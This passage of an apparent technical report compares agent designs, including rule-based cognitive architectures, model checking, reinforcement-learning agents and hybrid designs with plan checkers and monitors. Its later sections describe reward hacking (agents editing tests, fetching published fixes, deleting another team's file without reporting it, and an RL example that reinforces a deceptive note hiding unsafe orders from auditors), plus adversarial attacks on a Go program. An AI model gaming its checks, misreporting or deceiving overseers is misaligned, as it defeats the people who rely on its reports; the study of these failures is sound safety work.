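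ACT-R, a framework for modelling human cognition, chooses between matching rules by their numerical utility, according to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026). Soar instead creates a substate if it cannot resolve the choice. Each fact in ACT-R's memory has an activation level, which affects how long the model takes to retrieve it. A psychologist could use ACT-R to predict how quickly a pharmacist would recall a drug interaction.

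### Beliefs, goals and adopted plans

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores three kinds of information. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. "Belief" is a technical term for a statement in the agent's memory. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing.

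The developer also writes a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard (conditions that must hold before the agent can adopt the plan) and a list of actions. In a simplified form of Gwendolen, a language for programming BDI agents, the surgery's plans might be:

```
+!renew : { B kidney_normal, B no_clash } <- write_order
+!renew : { B kidney_low }                <- message_clinician
+!renew : { ~B kidney_tested }            <- message_clinician
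```

Here `+!renew` means that the agent has acquired the goal of dealing with a renewal, `B` means that it believes something, and `~B` means that it does not. The third plan covers the missing test. Its guard holds whenever the agent's memory contains no belief that the patient has had the test, so the agent needs no evidence that the test is missing.

Once the agent adopts a plan, it is committed to it, but other rules can end the commitment. Dennis and colleagues programmed a cruise control agent with the goal of driving at the speed limit. If the agent stops believing that its distance from the car ahead is safe, it brakes. If it reaches the speed limit and then slows down, it adopts the goal again. The driver's actions override the agent's decisions, but the agent still accelerates only if it believes this is safe. The surgery could add a similar rule that drops the renewal if a clinician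 stops the drug.

An agent with explicit beliefs and plans can also use them to explain its actions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design for a robot that inspects stored nuclear waste. If an operator asks why the robot went to waypoint C instead of B, the software can look up the belief that triggered the change, such as an obstacle on the way to B. If an inspector asks why the robot can't go to a certain place, the agent tries out the instruction without moving and reports which condition prevents it.

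Such an explanation comes from the data that determined the choice, so it avoids unfaithful written reasoning if the software records and translates that data correctly. However, Luckcuck and colleagues left the design's implementation to future work and warned that existing explanation tools for BDI agents might suit programmers better than operators.

### Checking every possible run

The surgery's three plans are easy to read, but none applies to a patient who has a normal kidney result and takes a drug that interacts badly with metformin. A reader could easily miss this gap, and a test would reveal it only if it included such a patient.

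A model checker searches for such cases systematically. AJPF, the checker that Dennis and colleagues used, runs the agent's actual program on a modified Java virtual machine. It can save the program's state, follow one continuation, then return to the saved state and try another. The researchers list the perceptions and messages the agent might receive. Each time the agent acts, AJPF explores every combination of these inputs and checks whether each resulting run satisfies the required property. A run may continue forever, but the search can end because the program has only a finite number of states.

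If a run breaks the property, AJPF returns it as a counterexample. For the surgery, the property might be that every request eventually leads to an order or a message to a clinician. AJPF would find the patient with the interacting drug and show the steps that left the request unanswered. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) used AJPF to check that a simulated taxi chooses the least damaging collision when it cannot avoid one. The environment was simple, a square grid with stationary obstacles.

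Dennis and colleagues tested a more realistic program, which controls satellites flying in formation. One property they proved was that a satellite tells its leader it is holding its position only if it believes that the middle is its assigned position and that it is holding that position. In logic:

$$\Box\big(\mathbf{A}\,\text{send}(\text{leader}, \text{maintaining}) \Rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\text{my\_position\_is}(\text{middle}) \land \mathbf{B}\,\text{maintaining}(\text{middle})\big)$$

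The symbol $\Box$ means "at every moment", $\mathbf{A}$ refers to the satellite's latest action, and $\mathbf{B}$ to its beliefs. The check covered 472 states and took 3 minutes 15 seconds on a laptop.

The researchers also found errors that simulation and physical testing had missed. For example, the program had no plan for a thruster that broke again after the agent had repaired it. The researchers added plans for such cases. Even readable code can therefore behave unexpectedly when inputs arrive in combinations its developers never considered.

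### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers the agent's choices given its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. A satellite with a faulty sensor could believe it was in position while drifting away, and its message to the leader would still satisfy the property. Dennis and colleagues chose this limit because nobody can model the physical world completely, and they wanted every assumption about it to be visible rather than hidden in a simulation.

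Their rescue robot example shows how to connect beliefs with facts. AJPF proved that the robot either believes it has seen the trapped person or eventually believes it has visited every square of a grid. To conclude that it will actually find the person, the researchers also had to assume that the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

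The surgery could prove that its agent never writes an order without believing that the kidney result is normal:

$$\Box(\mathbf{A}\,\text{write\_order} \Rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\text{kidney\_normal})$$

This would rule out one way of harming a patient. But if the laboratory files another patient's result in the record, the agent will form a false belief and write a dangerous order without violating the property. The surgery would need a separate check on how results enter the record.

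The same method is much less useful for a ReAct agent. A checker could allow for any action from the language model at any time, but it could then prove only what the harness enforces.

### The costs of explicit rules

Exhaustive checking becomes expensive as the number of inputs grows. If an agent has $k$ independent yes-or-no perceptions, there are $2^k$ combinations to explore each time it acts. Ten perceptions give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. The satellite program became much slower to check when the researchers allowed its thrusters to fail:

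| Possible failures | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No thruster fails | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

Part of the increase arises because the three checks cover slightly different properties. For the property in the middle row, the researchers could not include the other two thrusters because the logical model became too large to build in a reasonable time. They acknowledged that the technology was very slow. A faster computer would help, but each additional yes-or-no perception can still double the number of combinations.

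Writing the knowledge is a larger obstacle for most applications. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) write that cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI because they need many rules in advance and work only in domains that developers can describe in logical statements. A developer can write such statements for kidney results and drug interactions, but a hospital letter may express the same decision in many ways.

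An agent of this kind also needs a component that turns raw input into statements its rules can use. The satellites have a separate component that converts measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into statements such as "a thruster is broken". The surgery's agent would need one that reads the scanned letter and produces a statement such as "the hospital has stopped metformin". A language model could read the letter, but that would make the agent a hybrid and bring back some of the risk of prompt injection.

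Laird notes that matching rules takes significantly more computation as working memory grows, so Soar keeps most of its facts in a separate memory and retrieves them when needed.

### Language models as authors of the rules

Developers can save labour and still inspect an agent's rules if a language model writes them before the agent runs. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on 100 puzzles about measuring water. A typical puzzle is to obtain exactly one litre with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. One language model writes Soar rules from a description of the puzzle, and Soar runs them. A second model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, which the first model uses to revise the rules. Both models can consult Soar documentation and a collection of example rules, to which the system adds its best solutions.

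| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Basic hand-written rules | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no example | 0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, no example | 0% | – |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with a smaller Gemini model | 86% | 14 |
| NL2GenSym with a Qwen model | 91% | 16 |

The shortest possible solutions averaged about eight cycles, so the best rules were close to optimal. But the comparison with the hand-written rules is less impressive than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues used deliberately basic rules that did little to guide the search, and counted a run as a failure after 500,000 cycles. The hand-written rules solved every puzzle outside the hardest group, while both versions of NL2GenSym missed some. NL2GenSym did better only in the hardest group, where its two versions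 solved 77% and 87% of the puzzles, compared with 47% for the hand-written rules.

The models' example was the hand-written rule set that NL2GenSym also started from, so when they had only one attempt, they often broke working rules. NL2GenSym did better because it used feedback from running the rules. Without the second model's suggestions, its success rate fell by 23 percentage points, and solutions took thousands of times as many cycles as necessary.

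The improved rules were readable. One set ruled out returning to a combination of water levels that had already been tried, and another ruled out emptying an empty jug. A developer can understand such rules without knowing how the language model arrived at them.

*Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT on translating a simple counting program between the two architectures, with six attempts in each direction. The initial syntax error rate was 67% for translations into Soar and 72% for translations into ACT-R. Experts pointed out the mistakes and revised the prompts. The paper reports a 100% success rate after two rounds, but it also reports an average of 2.5 rounds in one direction and 2.2 in the other, which suggests that some translations needed more than two.

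These error rates are poor evidence about current models, because Ganeriwala and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the water-jug study also used old models. Even with better models, it may still be hard to decide whether the rules are right. Soar can show immediately whether a jug contains one litre, and anyone can check whether a program counts correctly, but no simulator can show whether the surgery's rules for metformin are medically sound. A model checker can test rules regardless of who wrote them, but a clinician still has to decide which properties the rules should satisfy.

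### Language-model agents with the same vocabulary

Many developers of language-model agents now use terms such as "episodic memory" and "decision cycle". Sumers and colleagues propose CoALA, a common framework for such agents that takes these terms from cognitive architectures such as Soar. A CoALA agent has a working memory and long-term memories for experiences, facts and procedures. It can act on the outside world or on its own memory. In each cycle, it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

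The link between the two traditions is more than a metaphor. A rule in an early rule-based system replaces one string of symbols with another. Sumers and colleagues describe a language model as a probabilistic version of this. Given a text $X$, it adds a continuation $Y$ with probability

$$P(Y \mid X)$$

A rule-based system stores its possible replacements as a list that people can read. A language model learns an enormous range of continuations from its training data, so nobody has to write them, but they are implicit in billions of numbers that people can't read in the same way. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model's behaviour hard to analyse or control.

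The shared vocabulary can therefore mislead a buyer. Procedural memory consists of explicit rules in Soar, but in CoALA it includes the language model's weights as well as the agent's code. A surgery could examine every rule in Soar's procedural memory, but only the code in CoALA's. An agent with a "decision cycle" may also leave the decision entirely to a language model. Under CoALA's classification, ReAct only proposes an action and has no separate step for evaluating alternatives.

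### Commitment and reconsideration

Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, look for mechanisms that cognitive architectures share and language-model agents lack. They find that in many older designs, the agent generates candidates, commits to one, and later reconsiders it. Reconsideration can confirm the choice, return it to the list of candidates or remove it. BDI agents follow this process with plans, and Soar follows it with operators.

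Wray and colleagues point out that ReAct has no explicit step for making a commitment. If the prescription agent writes "I will check the kidney result before ordering", it may or may not do so. The harness keeps no separate record of the commitment, so it cannot detect when the agent fails to follow through, or reassess at set points whether the commitment still makes sense.

A planner-executor agent comes closer, since its plan is an explicit commitment, but many such agents reconsider the plan only after a step fails. If the hospital stops the metformin after the agent has read the record but before it writes the order, no step fails and the agent continues with its plan. A BDI agent would drop the goal as soon as it received the new information, provided someone had written a rule for doing so.

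Wray and colleagues say that asking the model to review its latest answer is not an adequate substitute, because the review can be as unreliable as the answer. They add that language models tend to resist major changes of direction. However, they present the value of explicit commitment as a question for experiments and report no test of whether adding it would improve ReAct.

They also suggest that language-model agents could save the results of their reasoning for later use, as Soar does by chunking. A ReAct agent may work out what to do about a missing kidney test from scratch for every patient. A saved rule would reduce the computation needed and make the agent's behaviour more consistent, and a clinician could read the rule before the agent used it again. But earlier work on cognitive architectures found that as rules accumulate, searching through them can take more computation than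 they save.

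## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers specify what counts as success, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to it. Unlike the developers of Soar and belief-desire-intention agents, they don't have to write a rule for each situation, but no one can read the resulting neural network like a list of rules.

Reinforcement learning produces two kinds of agent. Some start from random behaviour and learn a single environment, such as the board game Go. Others are language models that can already follow instructions, which developers train further on tasks involving tools.

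### The objective and one update

Let $r_t$ be the reward the agent receives after step $t$, and let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in its network. Training looks for the $\theta$ that gives the highest expected discounted reward over a run of $T$ steps:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

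A policy-gradient method runs the agent, adds up the rewards and adjusts the network:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient term gives the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The update therefore makes $a_t$ more likely when $G_t$ is above $b$ and less likely when it is below.

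Suppose the surgery rewards its prescription agent with 1 for closing a request and 0 for leaving it open, regardless of whether any order it writes is safe. When a patient has had no kidney test, the agent writes an order 20% of the time, which closes the request, and otherwise messages a clinician, which leaves it open. In a minimal policy with one adjustable number, a baseline of 0.2 (the average reward) and a step size of 1, a single run that ends in an order raises the probability of an order from 20% to 32%. A run that ends in a message also raises it, to just under 21%, because the message's reward of 0 is below the baseline.

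### Policies trained from scratch for one environment

A policy of this kind can be very strong. It can also be fast, because it chooses an action with one pass through its network, without writing text first. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the moves the search ranks highest. This training method differs from the update above, but the program still improves through trial and error.

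*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo's network without search played about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches, it was much stronger than the best humans. Training KataGo took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

The surgery could train a similar policy in a simulator, using only the coded fields of patients' records. The policy would handle requests almost instantly. Like the coded-fields script described earlier, it would ignore all letters, genuine or tampered with. Extending it to referrals would require a new simulator and new training.

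The policy might also mishandle a missing test result. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. If the software represents a missing creatinine result as zero, the policy could treat an untested patient as one with exceptionally healthy kidneys. Training in a simulator that contained only tested patients would not have corrected this error.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

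In the Go experiments, Wang and colleagues tested whether great strength in ordinary play protects a policy in unusual situations. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, but the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position. During training, the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, used the network to predict KataGo's replies, and learned only from its own moves. It began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

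The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary.

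The new adversary led KataGo to let it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Against the original program, it won more than 97% of games at superhuman settings and 72% at ten million visits. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

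The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it had learned to exploit one weakness in KataGo. Human experts could learn the same trick and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. More search by KataGo reduced the adversary's win rate, but even an enormous amount didn't remove the weakness.

### Three attempts to repair the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new adversaries against the defended program.

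KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
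|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples of the attack, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences increased the compute needed for attacks and sometimes made the attacks much less effective. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a fixed attack also took little compute. But a program that had learned to resist one ring-shaped attack would lose to another that differed in details a human would consider minor. The 91% result came from a different kind of attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit.

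Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because the transformer had it too. A program that only plays opponents like itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake. The flaw remains despite these repairs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the known imperfections of programs trained this way.

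These results concern an opponent who deliberately searches for a weakness, so they don't show how often a policy would fail in ordinary use. But they do show that a policy with an excellent average record isn't necessarily robust. Go is also easier to defend than most domains, because an attacker has few possible moves and the program has trained against an opponent from the start.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

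Policy extraction replaces the network with a policy that people and verification software can examine, commonly a decision tree. The tree is a series of simple questions, such as "is the kidney result less than a year old?", and each sequence of answers leads to an action.

Training a tree only on records of the network's behaviour works poorly. The tree makes small mistakes and ends up in situations that the network would have avoided, so the records contain no examples of what to do there. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, solve this by running the tree, asking the network what it would do in each situation the tree reaches, and training a new tree on the enlarged collection. They also give more weight to situations in which a wrong action is costly:

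$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If every action in a situation leads to much the same result, a wrong choice by the tree there loses little reward.

The extracted trees performed as well as the original networks on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, playing a simplified version of the video game Pong, and playing Atari Pong. The researchers then proved that the tree for the simplified game never loses and that the tree for the cart keeps the pole stable.

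Extraction therefore did not reduce measured performance on these tasks, but the tasks were easy to describe. Even for Atari Pong, the tree received positions and speeds instead of the raw picture. A Go move may depend on stones all over the board, so a tree that matched KataGo would probably be far too large to read. A smaller tree would be easier to check but would copy the network less accurately.

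The surgery's coded fields suit a tree better. Software could prove that every path ending in an order requires a recent kidney result. The proof would apply only to the tree, so the surgery would have to use the tree instead of the network. The tree would also repeat the network's mistakes wherever nobody had thought of a property to check.

### Language models trained further on agent tasks

A language model begins reinforcement learning with broad knowledge, which Arunkumar and colleagues credit for its ability to handle tasks it has never practised. The training changes how the model uses that knowledge over a long run, and doesn't have to teach it facts such as what a kidney test is.

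The usual method uses tasks that a program can check, such as repairing software until its tests pass. The model attempts the same task several times with real tools, the program grades each attempt, and the group's average grade is the baseline $b$. This lets developers grade large numbers of runs without paying people to read them.

Reinforcement learning suits long tasks that use tools because the reward depends on the whole run. A model trained to imitate recorded expert runs gets few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because experts make few. In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on runs containing its own mistakes, and a run in which it detects a failed command and recovers can still earn the full reward. By the earlier calculations, small gains in accuracy per step and better recovery both greatly increase the chance of finishing a long task.

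Compounding errors also limit this method. With 95% accuracy per step, a model completes a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time, so a group of eight attempts has less than a 5% chance of containing even one success. If all eight fail, each attempt's reward equals the group average and the model learns nothing. With 99% accuracy per step, 97% of groups contain both successes and failures. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can sometimes complete. Even then, the simplest updates reward every action in a successful run, including useless or careless ones.

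### Dependence on the training harness

The model also learns habits suited to the harness in which it trains. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates two reasons why a model might score differently in a new harness:

$$\text{performance} = C(H) - M(\theta, H)$$

The ceiling $C$ is the best result that any policy could achieve in harness $H$, and the mismatch $M$ is how far this model falls short of it. On MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks, further training moved the model's preferences towards what was best in the training harness and made them specific to that harness. A new harness that let the model send several clicks at once raised the ceiling slightly and the mismatch by about ten times as much, so performance fell. The model did better after training in the new harness than after continued training in the old one.

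In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) found that models tuned on one harness can lose up to 29 percentage points in another (cited in Liu and Han, 2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*). They tested open models in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The models had learned by imitating recorded runs, so the experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning has the same effect.

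| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before tuning | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, before tuning | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The 29-point drop occurred when Nebius was moved from OpenHands, where it was trained, to the minimal mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego dropped 44 points in OpenCode, but mostly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls. Nex-N1 lost 35 points in mini-swe-agent even though it was trained on runs in several formats.

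Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that tuning causes the gap, because untuned models vary by fewer points. This is only partly convincing, because the untuned models had fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, a larger share than any of the three models tuned from it. The Nebius results support the conclusion, since Nebius lost 59% of its score there and its untuned version lost 44%. Nebius still outscored its untuned version in all four harnesses.

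The results of reinforcement learning can also depend on the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites results from Polar, a training framework, in which the same model gained between 0.6 and 22.6 points depending on the harness. Training in many harnesses may help. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained that way held up better in unfamiliar harnesses than models trained in only one, and improved in skills such as tracking the state of a task and recovering from errors.

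Some commercial models may depend less on one harness. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 21 of 45 hard programming tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in three others. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the model performs better in DeepSeek's harness.

A new safety feature can therefore change how well the surgery's agent works. If the surgery adds an approval step or renames the tool for writing orders, a model trained without those changes may handle them badly. The surgery should repeat its tests after every such change, even if the model is the same.

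### Passing the check by other means

Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for passing a check, however it does so. A programming agent can pass its tests by repairing the fault, but it may also be able to edit the tests, write code that recognises the test cases or find the expected answers in a file. These shortcuts are forms of reward hacking. If a shortcut succeeds more often than repairing the fault, training makes it more common. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers have encountered this problem as they began using reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as programming.

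Liu and Han had agents repair faults in open-source software. In early runs, the agents had internet access and could look up the published repairs. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair in 312 of 439 attempts, and Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the repair passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked network access instead of relying on the prompt to prevent lookups.

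A model rewarded in training for looking up existing repairs would learn to search for answers instead of finding faults, and that habit would be useless for a fault nobody had repaired before. A programmer at work might still be right to look for an existing repair.

Agents can also start taking shortcuts without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents based on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, 33% cheated. The models' earlier training may have encouraged this, but the experiment changed only what the agents saw.

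Shortcuts are difficult to detect because an agent that takes one successfully appears to have completed the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into a set of command-line and programming tasks, so that software can record when an agent takes one without a person or language model judging the run. As described earlier, penalising suspicious thoughts in a model's written reasoning can teach it to leave them out.

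### Cheating rates in current agents

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

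Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be due to chance. Rates also vary widely among models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than its Gemini 3.8 Flash.

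The tracker compares whole systems that differ in size, training data, safety training and much else, so a high rate doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, two older models with a common base, allow a closer comparison. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained much more heavily by reinforcement learning, exploited loopholes substantially more often on the same tasks. But only V3 had learned from written examples of good answers, so the difference may not be due to reinforcement learning alone.

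Cheating can spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. Faisal reports that in Anthropic research from August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misbehaviour.

### What a reward for closed requests would teach

Rewarding the prescription agent for closing requests sounds reasonable, and the surgery's software can count them automatically, but it would teach the agent to place orders for patients with no kidney test. For such a patient, an order earns 1 and a message to a clinician earns 0, so training would make the order more likely whichever action the agent tried, as the earlier update showed. The reward wouldn't discourage the agent from following the planted letter either, because an order for a double dose also closes the request. If the software let the agent close a request by telling the patient to telephone the surgery, training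 might favour that over every other action.

The surgery could penalise unsafe orders. Suppose a clinician audits a share $q$ of orders and the agent loses 10 points for each unsafe one the audit finds. An unsafe order then has an expected reward of

$$1 - 10q$$

If the clinician audits 5% of orders, an unsafe order still earns 0.5 on average, more than a message earns. Messaging becomes the better choice only if the clinician audits more than 10% of orders.

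With a 15% chance of a penalty, the unsafe order has an expected reward of -0.5, so training would discourage it. But suppose that in some runs the agent happens to add a false note, "kidney function monitored by hospital", which leads the clinician to overlook half the unsafe orders they would otherwise catch. The chance of a penalty falls to 7.5%, and an unsafe order with the note earns 0.25 on average. Training would then reinforce both the order and the note, even though nobody intended to reward deception.

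A better reward would take the kidney result directly from the laboratory's system, which the agent can't edit, and give credit for messaging a clinician when the result is missing. If a message always earned as much as an order, though, the agent could send every routine request to a clinician without losing any reward. The surgery could give full credit only for messages about requests that need a clinician's judgement, but someone would first have to decide which requests those are. The surgery could also keep a separate block on unsafe orders, as described in the next section, so that patients' safety didn't depend on getting the reward exactly right.

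## Hybrid designs that pair a learned model with rules or a checker

If the surgery adds a written rule that can block its learned model's orders, the agent becomes a simple hybrid. Developers build hybrids to combine the flexibility of a learned model with some of the predictability of rules. How well this works depends on what the rules cover and which part of the system makes the final decision.

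### Checking a plan and returning the errors

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop in which a language model guesses plans and separate critics check them:

```
feedback = none
repeat at most 15 times:
    plan = model(problem, feedback)
    errors = everything the critics find wrong with plan
    if errors is empty: return plan
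    feedback = errors
report that no plan was found
```

A critic can be a plan validator, a simulator or a set of software tests. "Hard" critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it. "Soft" critics evaluate style and may be language models. People help write the critics' rules once for each domain, but they don't prompt the model between rounds.

If the hard critics never accept a faulty plan, the loop never returns one, but it returns a plan only if the model eventually guesses a good one. In Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved about 34% of problems with one attempt and no critic. When a plan validator reported its errors, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. When researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely guessed a plausible plan.

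The claim that language models can't plan is based on results from models that are now old. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) revisited it by checking every plan and action against a formal model hidden from the agent. It found little evidence that agent architectures make language models competent planners, and no language model succeeded on more than 40% of tasks when acting step by step. A checker would be useful even if language models planned well, because a model that plans correctly 99% of the time still makes mistakes that a sound checker would catch.

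He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, apply the idea to agents that use business tools. A language model drafts formal rules from an organisation's written policy, and people correct them. In their notation, the surgery might write:

$$\forall c{:}\,\text{WriteOrder}.\ \exists c'{:}\,\text{KidneyResult}.\ \ c' \prec c \,\wedge\, c'.\text{patient} = c.\text{patient} \,\wedge\, c'.\text{result} = \text{normal}$$

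The agent may write an order for a patient only after looking up that patient's kidney result and finding it normal.

The agent's model then writes a plan as a small program with branches. An automated prover checks that every path through the plan gives each tool valid inputs, never gets stuck and satisfies the rules. If the check fails, the model receives the errors and may try again up to eight times. CaMeL also runs a program written in advance, but it applies its policies to each call only when the program reaches it.

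The model carrying out the plan can still depart from it, so a monitor checks each proposed call during the run. The monitor blocks the call if adding it to the record of earlier calls would break a rule. The agent then sees which steps of the plan remain and can choose another action.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, had these results:

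| Tasks | Completed without enforcement | Completed without enforcement or violations | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop customer service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and command line | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, but this was almost guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used to count violations. The completion rates, which are more informative, rose sharply in customer service. On the file tasks, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, though more of them without violations.

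The monitor improved results more than proving the plan correct did. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini completed 44% without a violation using an unchecked plan and 46% using a plan checked by the prover. Reusable, previously verified sub-plans raised this to 50%, and the monitor raised it to 60%. Soteria increased the cost of the airline tasks with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80 per task, because the model writes a new plan after every customer message. On the file tasks, which need only one plan, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

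### How much a verifier improves the results

Suppose the surgery's model proposes the right action 80% of the time, and a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of the bad proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the verifier accepts 720 of the 800 good ones and 10 of the 200 bad ones, so 98.6% of the 730 accepted proposals are right. The 270 rejected proposals, 27% of the total, go back to the model.

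In general, if proposals are right with probability $p$, and the verifier wrongly accepts a share $a$ of bad proposals and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of good ones, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)\,a}$$

The verifier reduces wrong actions from one in five to one in 73. If each new attempt has the same chances as the first, the model needs an average of 1.37 attempts per request.

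But the model may keep failing on the same requests. Suppose it always gets 80% of requests right and always gets the other 20% wrong, in a slightly different way each time. The verifier then has a 5% chance of accepting each bad proposal. With a limit of 15 attempts, it will accept a bad proposal for 54% of the requests the model gets wrong, and only 88% of all accepted proposals will be right. With a limit of three attempts, 96.6% of accepted proposals will be right. A loop with a perfect critic can safely run for many rounds, but the surgery should send a request to a clinician after a few rejections.

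The calculation also assumes that the verifier catches 95% of the mistakes this particular model makes. Suppose the verifier is a second copy of the model and misreads some records in the same way. It then accepts every bad proposal that results from a shared misreading, as well as 5% of the other bad ones:

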